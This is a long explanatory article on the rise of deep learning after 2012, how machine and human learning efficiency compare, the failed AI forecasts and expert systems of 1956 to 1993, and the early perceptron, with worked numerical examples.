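# The rise of deep learning after 2012 and the gap between machine and human learning efficiency

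## Programmed systems, trained systems and what learning efficiency means

Deep learning builds software by automatically adjusting a large set of numbers until the software's outputs fit a body of data. Programmers don't write out the rules of the task. The numbers belong to a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and "deep" means the network has many layers. Early neural networks date from the 1950s, but for decades most systems in practical use ran on hand-written rules. After 2012 deep learning took over in image recognition, speech, translation and game playing, and it now underlies almost everything people call artificial intelligence (AI).

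In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than the average English word) by adulthood. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Once trained, however, a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. Whether machines learn slowly or quickly therefore depends on whether one means training or learning from examples afterwards, and on what one counts as experience.

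### Telling a 3 from an 8

Suppose a computer has to decide whether a scanned handwritten digit is a 3 or an 8. Its input is 784 numbers, one for the darkness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 grid.

In a programmed system, people write the rules for the task. To tell a handwritten 8 from a 3, a natural rule is that an 8 encloses two holes and a 3 encloses none. This rule fails on some handwriting, because some people leave the top loop of an 8 open and some curl the ends of a 3 until they touch the middle. The programmer then has to decide how small a gap to treat as closed and how small a hole to treat as a smudge, and every such allowance causes new mistakes.

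Mathematicians at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro tested a careful version of the hole rule in *Weighted Persistent Homology* (2017). Their program grew a disc around every inked pixel, faster for darker pixels, and timed how long each hole stayed open. It called a digit an 8 if the second-longest-lasting hole survived more than twice as long as any third. In a set of 42,000 digits, the program found 3,430 of the 4,063 eights and wrongly flagged 1,450 other digits. Its accuracy was 95%, but a program that answered "not an 8" every time would score 90%. The mathematicians wanted to demonstrate a geometric method, so someone who spent longer on the rules could probably write better ones. That work would lead into what Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in the chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, calls "a morass of exceptions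 and caveats and special cases".

In a trained system, people supply examples and a procedure that adjusts numbers to fit them. A teaching notebook, *Traditional Programming vs Machine Learning*, compares programmed and trained systems at recognizing handwritten 4s. The programmed version uses four rectangles placed over the strokes of one particular 4, and accepts a new image only if it has nearly as much ink in each rectangle. This rule found 4.28% of the 4s in a set of test images, while a small trained network found 97.1%. A rule based on one image is a weak baseline, but trained networks also do well in absolute terms. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a network trained on 60,000 digits that misclassified 0.95% of 10,000 new ones.

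A system can be partly programmed and partly trained. Before the 1990s, as LeCun and colleagues describe, engineers usually wrote a program to extract distinguishing features from an image and trained only the last stage, which classified them. They had to rewrite the feature extractor for every new problem. Even in the 1998 network, the designers built in some knowledge by arranging its connections to reflect the fact that an 8 remains an 8 when it shifts a little on the page.

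### How training works

A neuron in such a network is a short formula. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another adjustable number called the bias, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. A common squeezing function is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.5 when the total z is zero and approaches 1 or 0 as z grows large in the positive or negative direction. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Nielsen's example network takes in 784 pixel values, passes them through a layer of 30 neurons and ends in ten output neurons, one for each digit. That makes 23,860 adjustable numbers, including the biases. People often call all of these numbers weights or parameters, and their initial values are random.

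Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss: a single number that is zero when the outputs are perfect and grows as they get worse. Counting wrong answers would seem the obvious choice. But a tiny change to one weight usually leaves that count where it was, which gives no hint of which way to move. A smooth loss, such as half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, responds at least slightly to almost every weight. The gradient is the list of those responses: for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as the weight rises. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

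new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

This example shows one step for a single neuron, using invented numbers. The neuron should output 1 for an 8 and 0 for a 3. Its two inputs are the amounts of ink at the left edge of the image, one for the upper half and one for the lower half. An 8 has strokes in both places, and a 3 mostly has none. The image is an 8, with inputs 0.8 (upper) and 0.6 (lower). The upper weight is 0.5, the lower weight is −0.5 and the bias is 0.

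1. The total is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, and σ(0.1) is about 0.525. The right answer is 1, so the loss is ½ × 0.475² = 0.113.
2. For this loss, the slope with respect to the total is (output − answer) × output × (1 − output) = −0.118. Multiplying by each input gives a slope of −0.095 for the upper weight and −0.071 for the lower one. For the bias the slope is −0.118.
3. With a learning rate of 1, the upper weight rises to 0.595, the lower weight to −0.429 and the bias to 0.118.

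The same image now produces an output of 0.583 and a loss of 0.087. The neuron is still unsure, but less wrong than before.

Training repeats this step over many images, usually averaging the slopes over small batches, and a method called backpropagation computes the slopes in every layer efficiently. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* reports that the example network read 91% of the test digits correctly after one pass through 50,000 training images and 95.42% at its best over thirty passes. Nielsen set the learning rate at 3 for that run. At 100, the network never did better than guessing, and a larger network with a learning rate of 0.001 reached only 21% after thirty passes. The amount of experience a network needs therefore depends partly on settings that a person picks.

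The digit networks use supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The answers are expensive because people usually have to label the images, but they give the procedure a precise target for each example.

Language models avoid the labelling by predicting the next word, or more exactly the next token, of existing text, which already contains the answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers run this procedure over a vast and varied collection of text in a stage called pretraining, which comes before any specialised training.

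Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, guided only by a reward. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. A chess program may make forty moves before receiving a single score for the win or loss, which doesn't show which moves deserved the credit. Patel points out that a language model must already have some chance of producing a correct solution before this kind of training can make correct solutions more likely, and he says this is why developers buy so many demonstrations from human experts.

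### Skill, experience and what came before

Learning efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Researchers also call it sample efficiency or data efficiency. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that it differs from skill, because a developer with unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce high skill at almost any task in a system that generalises poorly. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, after accounting for experience, task difficulty and priors, meaning whatever a learner brings to a task before it meets any of the task's data. This measure is useful whether or not it captures everything people ordinarily mean by intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that it does, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

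A single number cannot fully describe learning efficiency, because skill follows a curve as experience grows. The table gives invented curves for two learners, A and B, which practise telling 3s from 8s. Guessing would get half of the digits right.

| Training images | A: share correct | B: share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 52% |
| 100 | 85% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 96% |
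| 100,000 | 91% | 99% |

If the standard is 85% correct, A is the more efficient learner because it needs 100 images and B needs several hundred. If the standard is 95%, only B reaches it, within 10,000 images. Real learning curves cross like this fairly often. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, cite a comparison of learning methods in which the curves crossed in 15 of 36 cases, and they warn that a crossing may appear only with large data sets. Simple methods tend to do better with few examples, so Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, advises staying with them for small training sets.

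Now suppose that A had already trained on 50,000 handwritten letters, while B started from random weights. If we count the letters, A needed 50,100 images to reach 85%, and B looks far more efficient, although neither learner has changed. There is no agreed way to convert practice on letters into an equivalent amount of practice on digits, so neither way of counting is simply correct, and a claim about efficiency means little without a stated starting point.

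The curves also flatten. LeCun and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the gap between a network's error on new examples and its error on the training set shrinks roughly as k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the complexity of the learner, k is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many examples. Researchers later fitted related formulas, called scaling laws, to language models.

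### Three timescales

A learner's priors come from evolution and earlier experience. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes learning in nature as nested loops. Over many generations, evolution builds in general structure, such as intuitions about how objects move. Over a lifetime, an animal learns how families of tasks work, such as getting around cities. Within a single task, such as finding a restaurant in a new city, it adapts in minutes. Each slower loop supplies the priors for the faster one inside it. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) notes that when evolution builds in what animals once had to learn, learning becomes faster and more reliable but less flexible.

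For machines, engineering design roughly corresponds to evolution, and a training run to a lifetime. A trained model can then adapt within a single task. Researchers call this in-context learning when a language model does it using the text in its input, without any change to its weights. The correspondence is loose because a network that starts from random weights may have to learn during training some of what an animal inherits, and researchers disagree about how much an animal inherits.

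Wang recounts an old experiment with monkeys that shows how much the choice of timescale matters when judging learning speed. Every six trials the experimenters presented two new objects, only one of which brought a reward. The best strategy is to guess on the first trial and use the result to choose correctly on the rest. The monkeys learned to do this, but only after long practice with many pairs. Whether they count as fast or slow learners therefore depends on whether that practice is included.

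People and networks can both be tested on the two faster timescales. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) trained 530 people and a set of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same rule-learning task. They measured separately how well each could apply a rule to a new case and how well each could recall past examples. People and networks responded in very similar ways to changes in how varied or repetitive the training examples were.

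Many disputes about machine learning come from comparing different timescales. Patel observes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving car companies have needed vastly more data. The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and dealing with people. The objection is fair, but Patel counts those years too and still puts the difference at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or more. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher replying to the essay, agrees that the hours of practice alone are not a fair comparison. He adds that no known algorithm could spend eighteen years on general experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours.

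### Data, actions, energy and money

Efficiency also depends on which resource one is trying to save. The usual choice is data, but data is hard to count. LeCun and colleagues passed their 60,000 handwritten digits through the network twenty times, so it processed 1.2 million images but only 60,000 different ones. When they added 540,000 artificially distorted copies, the error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, so more processing of the same handwriting partly substituted for new data.

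For a robot or a game player, actions may be the scarce resource. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a collection of small unfamiliar games, counts the actions a player takes on a first attempt and compares the total with a human baseline. A player who already knew the rules would need fewer actions, and the extra ones go into discovering the rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the project behind the games, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as learning efficiency. That leaves out deliberation, since a model can generate thousands of tokens of reasoning between moves without raising its action count. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) accordingly reports token use separately from the game score. Clock time is a third measure. In work on humanoid robots, *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient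 Finetuning* (2026) measures the speed of pretraining in hours and the efficiency of later adaptation in steps taken in the environment. Many simulated robots practising in parallel can finish quickly while taking a huge number of steps.

Comparing learners by energy use gives yet another ranking. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or about 3,200 kilowatt-hours over eighteen years. A network's energy use depends on its chips as well as its learning procedure, so newer hardware can reduce the energy needed for the same training run without helping the network learn more from each example.

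Developers often decide what to build on financial grounds, which can favour a system that learns inefficiently from data. A company pays for a training run once and can then spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub, the code-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who could work on only one project at a time, but a model that needed as much data could still be a good investment.

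## 1956 to 1993: hand-written programs and forecasts that failed

The field of artificial intelligence took its name from a grant proposal. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for funding for ten researchers to work at Dartmouth College for two months in 1956. The four proposers conjectured that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They expected a "significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. They wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the larger obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of them.

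That conjecture suits programmed systems, since anyone who can describe a skill exactly can write it down as rules. The proposal also listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and Marvin Minsky had already built a small learning network. But Minsky, John McCarthy, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who founded the three leading American laboratories, came to favour programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Trained networks such as the perceptron became a marginal part of the field.

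### The early forecasts

In 1957 Simon gave a talk, written with Newell, that a journal published the following year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
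3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". He and Newell had worked with the programmer Clifford Shaw on a program that found proofs in logic. Elsewhere, one program had learned to tell two letters apart, another designed small electric motors, and a third played checkers fairly well. Chess was especially important to many early researchers because they believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else.

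For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original texts of this and many other early forecasts. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of any work a person can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

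Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate some of this. Simon's 1960 forecast appears in a discussion of economics, where he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. That qualification has held up, and it anticipates what roboticists later called Moravec's paradox. But it is about which jobs people would keep, and doesn't weaken his claim about what machines could do. In another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes, Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

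A more famous quotation probably should not count as a failed forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited a Stanford robot with abilities it did not have.

Many experts were never that optimistic. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky pressed John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to expect more of computers. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, and 42% expected it to take more than fifty.

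### Why the early programs did not extend

After their logic program, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade, according to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. For example, if you want to get to the airport, the difference is distance, and driving reduces it. If the car has no fuel, getting fuel becomes the next goal.

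The procedure works for any subject, but a person has to supply the possible actions and say which differences they reduce. Several actions usually look promising at each step, so the program has to try combinations, and their number grows quickly. In chess, a player typically has about 35 legal moves. If a turn is one move by one side, there are about 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways to play the next two turns. The table continues the count and gives the time a computer would need if it examined a million lines of play per second.

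| Turns ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would see less than two turns further in the same time. A program can safely skip some lines of play, because once it has found one good reply to a move it need not examine the others. In the best case this roughly doubles how far ahead it can look, but the number of positions to examine still grows exponentially with each further turn.

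In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the mathematician James Lighthill named this "combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of the field's disappointments. It affects knowledge as well as moves. If a program has to find three facts that together answer a question, it has 161,700 possible sets to choose from when it knows 100 facts and about 167 billion when it knows 10,000. A hundred times as much knowledge therefore means about a million times as many combinations, so a method that works well in a demonstration can become useless when it has more to work with.

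Researchers escaped the explosion by adding heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try and what to ignore. A chess program evaluated positions with a formula that its programmers had based on human experience of the game. By 1972 the best programs played at the level of English county club players. Lighthill objected that the intelligence in them was human and that the computer contributed mainly speed. Researchers also had to write new heuristics for every subject, since advice about protecting a king doesn't help prove a theorem. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell spent much of his later career on the limitations and inflexibilities that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of mind.

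SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), avoided the explosion by working only in a tiny world. It held typed conversations about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, moved them on request, and asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous. It could do this because Winograd had written a separate routine for each verb and there was so little on the table. Even in this world, according to Lighthill, a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another *Communications of the ACM* column, that Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the well-known dialogue and that the program never worked reliably even within its own world.

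In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had warned against reading too much into such demonstrations. Researchers described each success as a first step towards intelligence. Dreyfus replied that a first step is progress only if it is on a path to the goal, and that by the researchers' standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. He thought that people solve problems differently from these programs. A strong chess player notices which part of the board matters before counting out any moves, and a listener uses the situation to work out what an ambiguous sentence means. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write these abilities down as rules.

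We can't tell from his objection which approaches are dead ends. The early researchers' approach to chess eventually worked, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with an enormous search and a hand-built formula for judging positions. But it did not lead to programs with common sense or the ability to hold an ordinary conversation, as researchers had hoped work on chess would. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

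### Two official reports and a disputed winter

Translation was an early practical test. American agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work when they asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by Pierce, to review the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

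The committee drew on tests in which people reading unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editors could correct the output, but editing removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside translators charged $33.

In one sample that ALPAC printed, from a Russian article on space biology, the Air Force system translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". The Russian words have both meanings, and choosing between them requires some grasp of the subject, which the system lacked. A demonstration in 1954 had produced much more readable English because it used simple, selected sentences. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation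 would come one day but depended on basic knowledge nobody yet had.

After the review came out, Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that a few US government machine translation projects remained, one of them at the Central Intelligence Agency. Some histories, including a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, overstate the cuts by saying that the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation.

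Lighthill reviewed the field of AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1972. He approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to model the brain. He condemned the work in between, which he called "building robots" and which aimed at general problem-solving, language and hand-eye coordination. He wrote that programs succeeded only when they contained a great deal of human knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements.

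Lighthill presented himself as a layman who had spent two months reading about the field, and McCarthy noted in a review that the survey named many researchers but cited no particular papers. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied, in the same volume as the survey, that the work Lighthill condemned had a clear aim of its own, to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. But later mathematics supported Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion. Researchers found that many central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing belong to classes for which no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst cases.

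Haigh argues that the "AI winter" never happened, although many accounts say that money and interest dried up from 1974 to 1980. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books. A few elite laboratories did suffer, partly because Congress had told the Pentagon's research agency to fund only work with a direct military use. People from those laboratories later wrote many of the memoirs. The membership figures rule out a general retreat from the field, but they measure interest rather than money, so funding could still have fallen, and British support did collapse.

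### Expert systems

Lighthill had complained that programs worked only when they contained detailed human knowledge of one subject. During the 1970s researchers adopted this as a method, choosing valuable subjects and writing human knowledge of them into programs. Edward Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had built DENDRAL, called these programs expert systems.

MYCIN was a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. One of its rules, in plain English, was that if the patient has bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is some evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium.

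The 0.7 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. To investigate a possible diagnosis, MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and asked the doctor when it ran out of rules. The arithmetic for one patient might go like this, with invented inputs:

1. The doctor is certain of the first two conditions (1.0 each) and gives the third 0.8. The program uses the lowest of the three, 0.8.
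2. It multiplies this by the rule's own factor: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
3. A second rule, using different evidence, supports the same diagnosis with 0.4. The program combines them as 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

The second rule closes 40% of the remaining distance to certainty. This makes sense only if the two rules use separate evidence. If both depend on the same recent bowel operation and each gives 0.56, the formula yields 0.81, although the doctor has learned only one fact. Anyone adding a rule therefore has to know which existing rules overlap with it, and a set of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs that could overlap.

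People also had to choose numbers such as 0.7, whereas a trained system sets its numbers from examples. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. But the method needed hardly any data. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional, although the professionals who supplied those rules had needed years of experience to learn them.

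The best commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned customers' orders into complete configurations of compatible parts. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

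By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so DEC probably still came out well ahead. Few other companies had a problem worth $40 million a year to solve. Haigh describes how many companies bought expert-system software to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire scarce experts of another kind.

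### Cyc, the Fifth Generation and the collapse

Douglas Lenat thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked everyday knowledge. In the early 1980s he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down. He estimated that an encyclopaedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has about 30 million rules, but it never reached that stage. One reason Haigh gives is that a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. "There are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire" are both reasonable entries, but they contradict each other, and a program using ordinary logic can derive any statement from a contradiction. Someone has to mark the first as a statement about the world and the second as a statement about a novel, and everyday knowledge contains many such cases.

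Governments joined in after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a large American response, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. American companies formed a research consortium, which housed Cyc. The Pentagon started a Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain restored much of the support it had cut after the Lighthill report. By the time the Japanese project ended in 1992, it had produced parallel computers that ran logic programs quickly, but no machine that could converse as planned and little that companies wanted to buy.

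At a conference in 1984, when the boom was still growing, Drew McDermott of Yale University described a worst case for the next five years. The Pentagon's programme, its self-driving vehicle and the Fifth Generation would all fail, the start-ups would close, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding. He said some colleagues called this an "AI Winter". McDermott thought it unlikely, but Haigh finds that by the end of the decade it was happening much as McDermott had described.

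The market for Lisp machines was among the first to collapse. Lisp was the main programming language of American AI, and two companies founded by people from MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By the late 1980s ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Cheaper general-purpose hardware would have hurt these companies even if expert systems had kept selling, so their failure is weak evidence about expert systems. Interest in artificial intelligence as a whole also declined, and by 2010 books mentioned it less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak.

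### Scoring the forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts and any deadlines they had. Whether a few of them came true depends on how generously one reads the wording.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal (1955): a significant advance in one summer | 1956 | Missed, by McCarthy's own later account |
| Simon and Newell (1957): computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
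| Simon and Newell: computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell: critics accept computer music | 1967 | No agreed date |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Never |
| Simon (1960): machines can do any human work | 1980 | Not yet, especially for physical work |
| Good (1962): machines that design better machines transform science | 1978 | Missed; in 1970 he moved the date to about 1994 |
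| Minsky (1967): AI substantially solved | about 1997 | Missed |
| Letters to Lighthill (1972): machines exceed human intelligence | 2000 | Missed |
| ALPAC (1966): useful machine translation is not near | no date | Correct for decades |
| Lighthill (1972): no general learning system with broad knowledge | 2000 | Correct |
| Lighthill: handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" | no date | Wrong by the 1990s |
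| Drew McDermott (1984): collapse of the boom, as a worst case | 1989 | Largely correct |

It is hardest to say when the theorem forecast came true. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But mathematicians could still argue about its importance, and people had stated the conjecture, so a strict reader of "discover" might say the forecast had still not come true. The music forecast is also hard to date, because Simon's own example from 1957 had already pleased one judge.

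The sceptics did better on dates, but they also made mistakes. Lighthill thought that a machine could learn to recognise only a very small spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits, yet by 1997 people could buy software that took ordinary dictation. He was also wrong about handwriting, since the 1998 network of LeCun and colleagues misread fewer than one digit in a hundred. ALPAC was right about the technology but misjudged the demand. It found no shortage of translation and dismissed a fivefold excess of requests for one free service, arguing that people always want more of anything free. People went on to use vast amounts of translation once machines made it almost free.

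In her 1983 AI textbook, Elaine Rich gave two sentences to learning programs that start from a random network, and wrote that none had met with any success. The networks that became dominant after 2012 also start from random weights. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument applied only to hand-written rules. Many enthusiasts and sceptics assumed that computers would be limited to what programmers could write down.

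Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the Dartmouth proposers, forecast more accurately than most. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two.

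### Studies of forecasting

Famous failures make a biased sample, because people remember the most extravagant forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 published predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

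Expert forecasts often differed from each other by fifty years. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which does not support the popular joke that researchers always predict AI just in time to save their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no special skill. This did not surprise them, since people learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and a forecast about AI may take decades to fail.

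AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists corrections to the collection, including the removal of duplicates and of survey results that had been entered as single predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in the corrected version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The study is therefore poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The comparison with failed forecasts is also weaker than it may seem, because in 2012 only forecasts whose dates had passed could have failed. A forecast of "fifteen years" made in 2011, for example, referred to 2026.

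More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares when surveyed researchers expected AI to achieve particular tasks with what happened. They expected AI to write Python code for simple sorting algorithms in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected AI to beat the best human player of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, which had not happened when the comparison appeared. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he was wrong to think that acquaintances were making a bad bet by building careers around AI becoming enormously important.

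In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) instead examined the reasoning behind five well-known cases, including Dartmouth and Dreyfus. This approach avoids counting a guess and a detailed argument equally. It also fits a distinction in the Armstrong and Sotala study between progress that needs only labour and money, which people can often schedule, and progress that needs a new idea, which they usually can't. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859. Its age suggested to them that a proof was probably not close.

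## 1958 to 2011: neural networks before they won

In the late 1950s, while most AI researchers wrote rules, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory designed the perceptron, a machine that learned by changing the strengths of its connections. Random wiring connected light sensors to a layer of "association units", each of which responded to a small combination of sensors. A weighted sum of their outputs determined the answer. Training changed only the weights in this sum, so the perceptron had a single layer that could learn.

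### The perceptron

In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) described an early version of the perceptron in which units gained strength whenever they were active, while an experimenter forced the right response. He calculated that with 100 association units for each answer and 100 training examples of each shape, it would correctly tell squares from circles 92% of the time on shapes from its training and 85% on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7%, and further improvement would need more units.

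By the early 1960s Rosenblatt had a better rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake. The perceptron outputs 1 if its weighted total, including the bias, is above zero and 0 otherwise. If it outputs 0 when the correct answer is 1, the rule adds each input to that input's weight and adds 1 to the bias. If it outputs 1 when the correct answer is 0, the rule subtracts the same amounts.

Suppose a perceptron has to learn "or", which means outputting 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1. If all its numbers start at zero and it cycles through the cases (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), it makes four mistakes in total.

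| Mistake | Inputs | Output | Right answer | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

After that it gets every case right. A theorem guarantees that if any weights classify all the examples correctly, the rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections.

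On 8 July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the Navy, which was funding the perceptron, expected it eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* recounts. The finished machine, the Mark I, filled a room and had 400 light sensors.

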